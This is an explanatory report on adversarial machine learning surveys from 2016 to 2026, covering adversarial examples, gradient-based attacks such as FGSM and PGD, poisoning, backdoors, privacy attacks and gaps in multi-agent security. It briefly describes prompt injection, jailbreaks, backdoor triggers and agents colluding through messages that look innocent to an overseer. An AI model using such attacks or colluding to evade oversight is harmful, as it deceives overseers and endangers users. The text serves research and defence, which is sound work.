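# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models: what the surveys of the late 2010s and early 2020s reported, and why decentralised AI systems were studied less

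## What it means to attack a learned model

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make it fail, or to extract something its owner meant to keep private. For example, a spammer may reword an email until the filter lets it through, a saboteur may add doctored pictures to those an image recogniser learns from, or someone may query a medical model until the answers show whose records went into it. The study of such attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the field from ordinary computer security because these attacks exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, whereas a conventional intruder looks for a stolen password or a bug in the code.

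Between 2017 and 2022, dozens of review papers summarised thousands of studies of such attacks. Nearly all of those studies concerned a single model. Far fewer dealt with interactions among many learning systems, some of which may be hostile to the rest. The field's vocabulary developed from work on single models, so this report covers them first.

### How a classifier learns

Most of the early work concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of several categories. A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It uses the list to compute a score for each category, then outputs the category with the highest score.

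Training sets the parameters. The engineer supplies examples with their correct labels, and a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's answers are: the loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. The gradient of the loss is a list that shows, for each parameter, which way and how steeply the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes more examples and repeats. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, compress all this into one line,

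$$\theta \leftarrow \text{train}(f, X, y, r)$$

where $f$ is the model, $X$ and $y$ are the examples and their labels, $r$ stands for the random choices made along the way, and $\theta$ is the resulting set of parameters. It is a useful line to keep in mind, because an attacker may try to learn or tamper with almost anything on it.

An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, this gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss. Many attack algorithms start from this gradient.

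### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to images that they had altered by a hardly perceptible amount and that a neural network then misclassified. They stated the search for one as a problem in optimisation. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

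$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only ensures that the result is a valid image of $m$ pixel values. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, instead fix the largest change the attacker may make. They call an altered input $x'$ an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$. Here $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of difference, and $\epsilon$ is the limit, called the perturbation budget.

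Both versions depend on the assumption that a small change does not alter the true category. If someone repaints a 3 until it is an 8, a model that labels it "8" has made no mistake. The assumption is usually safe for photographs, since the two pictures can look identical to a person. For malware, the change does not need to be small. Carlini and colleagues note that the altered program must stay harmful and get past the detector, but may differ from the original as much as its author likes.

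Papers also differ on whether the model must have classified the original correctly, which affects the numbers they report. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who is free to pick the easiest wrong label needs no change in the other 20% of cases.

Three measures of difference dominate the literature. For a change $\delta = x' - x$ they are:

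- **$L_\infty$, the largest single change**, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. Under a budget of $\epsilon$ the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$.
- **$L_2$, the Euclidean length**, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It can stay small when the attacker makes many small changes.
- **$L_0$, the number of inputs changed**, regardless of how far each one moves.

None of these norms matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models built on them are "highly limited", but defend them as well-defined and argue that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. This judgement, which they do not prove, seems safest where the real attacker can do at least as much as the assumed one, and less safe where the real attacker cannot set pixel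 values directly.

### A worked example

A linear scorer, one of the simplest classifiers, might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. One set of input values scores 1.5, so the classifier answers "yes".

The attacker now lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. A thousand changes lower it by 2.0, to −0.5, which flips the decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

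*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form. If each of $n$ inputs can change by at most $\epsilon$ and the weights have average size $m$, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. With only 100 such inputs, the same change to each would move the score by 0.2, which is too little to overturn a score of 1.5.

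A formula in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) provides a check. It moves each input against the sign of its weight by twice the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 2 × 1.5 / 100 = 0.03. This lowers the score by 3.0, from 1.5 to −1.5. Half that move, 0.015, brings the score to zero, so any budget above 0.015 is enough to flip this decision, while a budget of 0.01 is too small.

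Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input is randomly raised or lowered by 0.02, the thousand effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.002 × √1000, or 0.06. Flipping the decision would take a shift about 24 times as large. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast in trained models. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

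The example also shows why the choice of measure matters. The attack above has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.02, an $L_2$ size of about 0.63 and an $L_0$ size of 1,000, the maximum possible. An attacker who had to change few inputs would instead move sixteen of them by a full unit each, provided those inputs can change that far. This lowers the score by 1.6, which is also enough. This attack's $L_0$ size is only 16, but its $L_\infty$ size is 1 and its $L_2$ size is 4. A defence that rules out the first attack may not help against the second.

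Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks, though not linear scorers, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to make them vulnerable. This hypothesis is one of several competing explanations.

### Measuring robustness

Ordinary testing asks how often a model errs on typical inputs. Robustness concerns the worst input within the attacker's reach, and Carlini and colleagues write one common version of it as

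$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The formula gives the highest loss $L$ that any permitted alteration can cause on a test input $x$ with correct label $y$, averaged over the test inputs. Many papers report a simpler measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

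The "max" is hard to compute because, for most networks, nobody can search every permitted alteration. Researchers instead run the best attack they have and record what it finds. A successful attack proves that the model is at least that weak, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor. Random testing doesn't solve this problem, because an adversary deliberately looks for rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

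### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, arguing that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could overwrite the model's parameters.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to be classified as benign, not the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals more coarsely, by the property the attacker violates: availability (the system stops being useful to others), integrity (it gives the answers the attacker wants) or privacy.

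An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows it completely, to black-box, where the attacker can only send queries or attack a substitute model. Grey-box cases lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Attacking a substitute works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. Black-box access varies widely, since some systems return a probability for every category and others return only the winning label. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds limits on the number of queries, computing power and time.

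Granting the attacker white-box access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows the design, because designs leak. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against an ignorant one, but the reverse is not always true.

Capability is what the attacker can change, such as test inputs, training examples, labels or the model's parameters. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) makes the same distinction between capability and knowledge, and observes that research often treats both as simply present or absent. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, define an adversary's "capabilities" as the amount of information available to it, which most other authors would call knowledge.

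*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that an attack's success rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. An attack that works 95% of the time with full knowledge of the model is not necessarily stronger than one that works 40% of the time with access only to the model's output labels.

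### The main classes of attack

An evasion attack targets a model that has already been trained. For example, a spammer might alter a message so that a trained spam filter doesn't flag it. Adversarial examples are used in this type of attack.

In a poisoning attack, the spammer instead interferes with the learning process, for example by getting junk mail labelled "legitimate" into the training data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters or the updates to them.

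A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. A spam filter with a backdoor works normally on ordinary mail and passes every check its owner runs, but lets through any message that contains a certain odd phrase. The attacker usually needs access to both the training data, to install the rule, and the later input, to trigger it.

The remaining attacks aim to obtain information without changing the filter's behaviour. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to recover details of the model, perhaps well enough to build a copy. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the content of the training records, which for a spam filter might expose private mail.

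Systems that generate text are open to further attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read alongside its legitimate instructions. The same questions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability apply, though a numerical limit on "small" changes suits text much less well than pixels.

### When there are several learners

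A decentralised AI system consists of several learning agents or parties that interact without any single party controlling all their data, aims or decisions. Trading programs owned by rival firms on the same market are a clear example. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat narrower definition, describing a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or a shared environment. The paper uses "decentralized" only for systems whose members may have competing objectives, not for cooperative teams built for one task.

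The paper's central claim is that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Two agents might collude through messages that look innocent to an overseer, or a fault might spread from one agent to the next. If this is right, testing each agent separately, as the single-model literature teaches, cannot settle whether the system is safe. The paper is a research agenda, though, and deliberately covers threats that are not yet widely observed in practice, so it is more a reason to investigate than a measurement of the danger.

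An outsider might attack a decentralised AI system, such as a market where firms use AI programs, by feeding false prices to one firm's program or tampering with messages between programs. These attacks look much like evasion or poisoning with more points of entry, but they also raise the new question of how damage to one program spreads to the others.

The other question is how the members themselves behave adversarially. A trading program might place orders chosen to mislead its rivals' models. It does this without breaking into anything, and the market may allow every order. The program may be designed only to profit, not to make the system fail. The perturbation budget, which is central to work on single models, has no obvious counterpart here, because the member chooses its own actions rather than making a small change to someone else's input. A threat model for this case has to state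 other things, such as how many members are hostile, whether they coordinate, and what each can observe.

An outsider can also attack from within by hijacking a member or joining under false pretences. Computer scientists call a member that may send arbitrary or malicious messages a Byzantine participant, whether the cause is a fault, a hijacking or the member's own interest. A defence that tolerates a few Byzantine participants may therefore work against both outsiders and hostile members, while one that only keeps strangers out does not stop a hostile member.

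Federated learning is the borderline case. Several hospitals, for example, might want to train one shared diagnostic model without pooling their patients' records. Each trains on its own data and sends only its parameter updates to a central server, which combines them. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues describes this as training "in a decentralized fashion", which is accurate for the data, but whoever runs the server decides how to combine the updates. The hospitals are also assumed to share a goal, which is why Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat federated learning as collaboration among cooperative participants and distinguish it from interaction among strategic agents. A hospital can still turn hostile and send corrupted updates, and Vassilev and colleagues name federated learning as one of the two settings where model poisoning is most prevalent. The apparent size of the literature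 on attacks by members therefore depends partly on whether it includes federated learning.

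## What the review papers covered and how they sorted it

Review papers differed on many questions about what the subject includes, such as whether federated learning belongs to it. The papers are good evidence of what researchers were discussing at the time and the terms they used. They are weaker evidence of what attackers can do, because they mostly summarise other people's experiments, and even weaker evidence that a topic has not been studied.

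### What each review let in

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) took the widest view. The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", computer security researchers' term for a paper that organises existing findings. It circulated in 2016 and appeared at a conference in 2018. *SoK* treats the model as one part of a chain in which a sensor collects data, software converts the data into numbers, the model gives an answer, and something acts on that answer, for instance by braking a car. It discusses attacks during training and during use, attacks on privacy, and defences, as well as fairness and accountability. Most of its examples concern classifiers because, as it notes, most of the research did. It concludes that a model's complexity, accuracy and resistance to attack are in tension, and that this may be unavoidable.

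*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviews more than ten years of research on evasion and poisoning, both in computer vision and in security tasks such as spam and malware detection. It mentions privacy attacks only in passing, and its threat model covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its main criticism is that many researchers tested models by looking for the smallest change that fools them. In the worked example above, that search would stop just past 0.015, where the decision flips. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker with a budget of 0.02 would use all of it to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. They therefore recommend plotting what they call a security evaluation curve, which shows accuracy as the attack gets stronger. Such a curve can reverse a ranking of classifiers, since one that does better on ordinary inputs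 may lose accuracy faster under stronger attacks.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) chose a much narrower scope in *Adversarial Examples*. They considered only attacks on deep networks that alter inputs after training to make the model give wrong outputs. They left out poisoning for lack of space and covered only papers published before November 2017. They concluded that almost every defence stops only some attacks, and that nobody had settled why adversarial examples exist or why they transfer. They also thought comparisons between papers were unreliable, because researchers used different datasets and models and most did not publish their code.

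In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) cover only computer vision and describe their survey as the first comprehensive one in that field. They present the attacks largely in date order, with separate sections for tests in real-world conditions, explanations and defences. They believe almost every laboratory attack they describe could significantly affect deep learning in practice, but only tests outside the laboratory can check that forecast.

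Pitropakis and colleagues (2019) wanted to bring order to the terms that different disciplines used. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), Pitropakis and colleagues sorted attacks by features such as when the attack happens and what the attacker knows, and left defences for later work.

### How the authors chose their papers

Papernot and colleagues chose "seminal and representative works" and admitted that they could not cite everything. Biggio and Roli do not describe a search. Yuan and colleagues give a cut-off date but no search terms. Akhtar and Mian thank several researchers for suggesting papers to add. These practices are normal for a survey by experts and probably catch the famous papers, but a reader can't tell whether the authors looked for a topic and found nothing, or never looked.

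Tekeste and colleagues report that they searched four databases for work published since 2002 and found 437 possible sources. They removed 25 duplicates, screened the remaining 412 and ended with 253 references, but do not report how many papers each of their selection criteria excluded. One criterion favours highly cited articles in reputable venues. This is a sensible way to exclude poor work, but it also disadvantages small or new topics. They concede that their taxonomy mainly reflects the most studied areas, image classification and language processing.

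Earlier work focused even more on images. Yuan and colleagues tabulate 18 studies that introduced or developed attack methods, all of which used at least one of three standard image collections (handwritten digits, tiny colour pictures, and a large set of photographs). Fifteen of the 18 assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The review accurately reflects a literature that was mostly about white-box attacks on images, so it is a poor guide to how vulnerable other systems were.

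Reviews also overlap, which can make a result look better supported than it is. Both Yuan and colleagues and Akhtar and Mian report the same experiment, in which changing a single pixel fooled networks on 70.97% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues name the image collection, whose pictures are only 32 pixels on a side, so one pixel is about a thousandth of the picture. Akhtar and Mian don't name it when they describe the result, which makes the attack sound considerably more alarming.

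Some of the reviewers were leading researchers in the field and covered their own work. Papernot and colleagues discuss several of Papernot's attacks and report that attackers can evade one of his defences. Biggio and Roli illustrate evasion with their own group's attack on the vision system of a humanoid robot. Experts can hardly avoid discussing their own work in a young field, but this affects which experiments become the standard examples.

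Reliance on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, is harder to judge. Biggio and Roli cite them, as do Yuan and colleagues. The field moved so fast that a survey limited to journal papers would have been out of date when it was published, but a survey that cited preprints could include a defence that was broken a few months later. Tekeste and colleagues compromised by searching for peer-reviewed work and admitting preprints only for widely used datasets, benchmarks and technical reports.

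### One sticker in several taxonomies

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign and a car's classifier reads it as a speed-limit sign. Yuan and colleagues describe a published version of this attack, in which researchers either covered the sign with a printed copy or stuck smaller patches on it. (They add in a footnote that a later study found the method ineffective against standard object detectors, which have to find the sign in a scene as well as label it.)

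There are two ways to get this result. The attacker may take an ordinary trained model and compute a pattern that it misreads. Alternatively, the attacker may have planted a backdoor during training, so that the model misreads any stop sign with a certain mark on it. Biggio and Roli reproduce a picture of this second case. The two stickers might look much alike from the road. By the reviews' own rules they belong in these places:

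| Review | Sticker computed to fool an ordinary model | Sticker that triggers a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Attack during use, against integrity, by someone who can reach the model only through its sensors | Attack during training, against integrity |
| Biggio and Roli | Evasion: altered test data, against integrity | Poisoning: altered training data or model, against integrity |
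| Yuan and colleagues | Targeted false negative, with further entries for how the attacker computes and limits the change | Outside the review |
| Tekeste and colleagues | Deployment stage, or testing stage if the model's assessors try it under controlled conditions | Data collection or training stage |

The reviews agree on separating attacks made before the model has learned from those made after. This distinction matters most to a carmaker, who might catch a backdoor by checking the training data or the model's supplier, but couldn't use those checks to find a sticker designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

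The reviews differ in what they record next. Papernot and colleagues record whether the attacker can set the model's input numbers directly or has to work through a camera, which separates a demonstration on a computer from one on a street. Yuan and colleagues record the size of the change, whether one pattern works on many images, and which datasets and models the researchers used. Akhtar and Mian divide attacks by the conditions under which the original paper tested them, so the same sticker pattern would move from their laboratory section to their real-world section once somebody printed it and photographed it on a sign.

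The reviews disagree more deeply about a variation on this example, in which an attacker makes the car see a stop sign where there is none, so that it halts on a motorway. Papernot and colleagues count this as a possible attack on availability, but in Biggio and Roli's grid of attacks, the cell for attacks on availability through test data is empty. Papernot and colleagues explain the difference by noting that availability is "ill defined" for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the whole system that depends on it. Reviewers could therefore identify some kinds of harm only by considering more than the single model, and most did not look very far beyond it.

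### The same words for different things

The surveys' labels for the attacker's knowledge sometimes contradict each other. For example, they differ on an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Papernot and colleagues call this attacker white-box, because they apply the term to anyone with some inside information about the model. Biggio and Roli reserve "white-box" for complete knowledge and call this case grey-box. Akhtar and Mian call it black-box because the attacker does not know the parameters. Yuan and colleagues define white-box attackers as knowing everything and black-box attackers as seeing only outputs, so neither of their labels fits this case.

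"Targeted" also has more than one meaning. Most authors use it when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular inputs or users, and call the other property "error-specific". They rightly warn in a footnote that the other usage causes confusion, but theirs is now less common. As noted earlier, Chakraborty and colleagues use "capabilities" for what others call the attacker's knowledge.

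Because the reviews define "black-box" differently, someone who averages their success rates for black-box attacks may be combining results for attackers who know the model's architecture with results for attackers who know nothing about the model.

### When did the field begin?

Akhtar and Mian start their history with Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper circulated in 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli treat the belief that the field began in 2014 as the main misconception about it.

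Their own history starts with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Such a filter works like the scorer in the worked example, with words in place of pixels. The spammer misspells words that count as evidence of spam, or adds words common in legitimate mail, starting with the most heavily weighted words to keep the message readable. Before 2010 researchers had proposed training filters with more even weights, so that the spammer would have to change more words. Before the work on spam, Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material.

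In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked in general terms whether machine learning could be secure, and proposed a taxonomy with three axes. These are influence (whether the attacker can affect training or only probe the finished model), the kind of security violation, and specificity (whether the attack concerns a particular instance or a wide class of instances). Biggio and Roli built their own scheme on this taxonomy, and Papernot and colleagues borrowed from it. Yuan and colleagues applied its axes to deep learning, so the reviews of deep learning sort attacks partly by categories that predate those attacks.

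Poisoning has a similar history. Biggio and Roli date the earliest examples to between 2006 and 2010. In one of them, Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter reject legitimate mail by including ordinary words in the spam it was trained on. Researchers held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and an annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it against their own attacks. The most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear. Biggio and his colleagues suspected that the attack was too weak, since it suited linear classifiers. They wrote an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's output, and it defeated nonlinear models, including neural networks. Šrndić and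 Laskov then used this attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network put it in a different category. They expected the object or its background to look different, but the changes were almost invisible. Changes this hard to see were new. Yuan and colleagues, who credit Dalvi's group with the first discussion of adversarial examples, point out that a person could easily tell the digits altered by Biggio's earlier attack from ordinary ones.

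So the two sides are partly dating different things. Biggio and Roli are clearly right about when researchers began to study attacks on learned models, since their case rests on dated papers and events that anybody can check. But 2013 or 2014 is a fair date for when imperceptible changes to the inputs of deep networks became a large research topic. Biggio and Roli also have some credit at stake. Their timeline dates papers by their peer-reviewed publication, which puts their group's 2013 attack a year ahead of Szegedy and colleagues.

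Tekeste and colleagues accept the earlier date but are unreliable on who disputes it. They list four reviews as seeming to accept 2014 as the beginning, including Biggio and Roli's, which argues the opposite on its first page. The list also includes the review by Yuan and colleagues, even though it credits Dalvi. Later, Tekeste and colleagues correctly describe Biggio and Roli as covering the years before deep learning. Their own account of those years covers much the same papers and workshops as Biggio and Roli's, so it adds little independent support for the earlier date.

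The late starting date led to duplicated work. Biggio and Roli complain that researchers on deep networks reinvented several known techniques, including attacks that use a substitute model and attacks that follow the gradient in many small steps. They also see little difference between adversarial training and the 2004 work of Dalvi and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a classifier on simulated attacks.

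### Specialised reviews and the NIST taxonomy

A taxonomy built for images fits other kinds of data poorly. Yuan and colleagues tried to extend theirs to malware and related detection tasks, but the column for the size of the change reads "N/A" for four of the five studies they list there. With text, the difficulty is that people notice the changes. Yuan and colleagues describe a study in which adding a distracting sentence to the end of a passage fooled all sixteen reading-comprehension models tested. The extra sentence left the correct answer unchanged, but it was not imperceptible.

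Later reviews covered single areas, and Tekeste and colleagues describe three of them. Ilahi and colleagues covered deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with applications such as power grids, autonomous driving and traffic control. Liu and colleagues covered "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a generative model's safety rules, and Deng and colleagues covered threats to AI agents that act in changing environments. Tekeste and colleagues object that the general reviews by Yuan and colleagues and by Pitropakis and colleagues leave out generative AI and agents. This is a little unfair, because Yuan and colleagues do describe attacks on reinforcement-learning programs and on generative models of their time, which compress a picture and rebuild it. Most of the chatbots that jailbreaks target came later.

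By 2025 the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues had incorporated some of this. It includes prompt injection, which has no counterpart in the reviews of 2016 to 2018, and Tekeste and colleagues credit NIST with separating threats to predictive AI, such as classifiers, from threats to generative AI. The taxonomy also keeps much of the older structure, including the three headings across the top of Biggio and Roli's grid, which were availability, integrity and privacy.

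A change in one of the smaller categories bears more directly on systems with several learners. Biggio and Roli group tampering with training data and tampering with a trained model under poisoning. Their example of a tampered model is a network that an attacker corrupts and publishes, hoping that a company will build a product on it. Vassilev and colleagues give model poisoning its own category, so the standard vocabulary now covers a hospital that sends corrupted updates to a shared model. They class this as poisoning of the shared model, rather than as one party acting against others.

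### What the general reviews said about several learners

The surveys said rather little about decentralised AI systems, and what they did say tends to appear under other headings. The reinforcement-learning studies that Yuan and colleagues describe involve programs playing Atari video games while an attacker alters the picture on the screen. Each study has a single learning program and a single outside attacker. A survey of computer vision, such as Akhtar and Mian's, would not be expected to say much about decentralised systems.

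Papernot and colleagues mention a case with two learners, in which Pinto and colleagues trained a robot to grasp objects while a second model learned to snatch them away. The aim was to make the robot better at grasping, and Papernot and colleagues note that the work was not motivated by security. Still, the set-up is close to what a study of hostile members would need, because two systems with opposed aims learn in response to each other.

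Biggio and Roli come closest to the subject when they discuss game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Dalvi and colleagues had already described spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Later researchers worked out when such games have a stable solution, assuming that each player knows everything about the other. Biggio and Roli doubt that these results carry over to practice, because real attackers follow no agreed rules and may want something other than the model assumes, and because the calculations require a great deal of computation for large datasets. Both objections would be stronger for a market with fifty participants. But this older work treated the opponent as someone who adapts, whereas a perturbation budget describes only what the opponent may do to one input.

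Biggio and Roli also report an alleged real-world case of one participant in a shared system corrupting what its rivals learn, with no outsider involved, though they present it as an example of poisoning. Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company, was accused of putting misleading samples into VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, so that competitors' products would flag harmless files. Biggio and Roli note that Kaspersky denied it. Because the accusation is unproven, it can't show how common such behaviour is.

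Tekeste and colleagues, writing much later, give federated learning more attention. They list malicious participants both under data collection, as a source of corrupted data, and under training, as senders of poisoned or Byzantine updates. Their survey follows one model from data to deployment, so it treats these participants as threats to that model. It has no obvious place for two finished models that collude with each other.

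Their search terms are another reason to doubt how much such reviews can show. The query required phrases such as "adversarial attack", "poisoning attack" or "backdoor attack", and did not include "multi-agent" or "Byzantine". It could easily have missed work by distributed computing researchers who used their own terms for malicious participants, even if they had published many papers.

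## Experiments with full access to the model

The reviews sort attacks differently, but they describe the same few methods for fooling an image classifier whose parameters the attacker knows. Akhtar and Mian, Yuan and colleagues, and a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), all put the attack by Szegedy and colleagues at or near the start of their accounts. That attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Most later attacks either made this search faster or adapted it to a different way of measuring the size of the change.

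The original experiments used the three standard image collections: MNIST (28×28-pixel handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change $r$ that makes a network give an image $x$ the wrong label $l$. An optimisation program has trouble with that problem as stated, because a label is all or nothing. A change that almost works produces the same label as no change at all. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

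$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Unlike the label, the loss changes smoothly, falling as the network's score for $l$ rises. The constant $c$ multiplies the size of the change to the image. If $c$ is too high, the program leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too low, the program alters the image more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues tried a series of values. The useful value is the largest one that still produces the wrong label, although they write of finding the minimum $c$. For each value they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that follows gradients, in a version that keeps every pixel within its valid range. The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so the result is only approximately the smallest change.

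"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported a barely visible adversarial example for every image tried, on every network studied. In one set of 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The altered photographs printed in the paper showed quite different things, but the network classified them all as "ostrich".

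They also tested linear classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. With the strongest penalty, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy down to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error on ordinary test digits rose from 7.4% to 20%. The rise in distortion is what we would expect from the 1,000-input example, since smaller weights reduce the effect of each small change. The higher error was an early sign that making a model more robust might make it less accurate.

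### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step. Close to the image $x$, the loss behaves almost like a straight line in each input:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$, each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as $g_i$. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

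$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attack requires one gradient computation. To make the model output a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

In the 1,000-input example, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so the method gives the attack described earlier. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the attack lowers the score by 100$\epsilon$, so a score of 1.5 reaches zero when $\epsilon$ is 0.015. The Euclidean length of that change is 0.015 × √1000, about 0.47.

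The straight-line approximation is exact for a linear classifier, so no other attack within the same budget can do more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered within a budget of 0.25.

For a deep network the method is only a guess, though often a good one. With the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people still read the digits easily. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment shows that the network fails on digits people can read, not that people wouldn't notice the change. On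 CIFAR-10 they report an error rate of 87.15% with a budget of 0.1, which applies to rescaled pixel values and so isn't a tenth of the brightness range.

### Many small steps

The gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only nearby. If the loss rises for the first half of the budget and then falls, one full-sized step lands beyond the peak. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several small steps, recomputed the gradient after each one, and clipped the total change to the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD):

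$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, it reduces any pixel change that exceeds the limit to the limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, so they can repeat the attack from different starting points and keep the best result.

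The extra steps make no difference on a linear scorer. With steps of 0.005, the score in the example goes from 1.5 to 1.0, 0.5 and 0, then to −0.5 at the fourth step. If the budget is 0.02, the projection cancels every later step. On deep networks, the extra steps make a large difference. Carlini and Wagner gave each image a random wrong label as a target and looked for the smallest budget that produced it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and the largest change to any pixel, averaged over the successful attempts.

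| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 42%, change of 0.26 | 51%, change of 0.029 | 2%, change of 0.064 |
| Many steps (iterated sign) | 100%, change of 0.19 | 100%, change of 0.014 | 99%, change of 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner's own attack | 100%, change of 0.16 | 100%, change of 0.013 | 100%, change of 0.006 |

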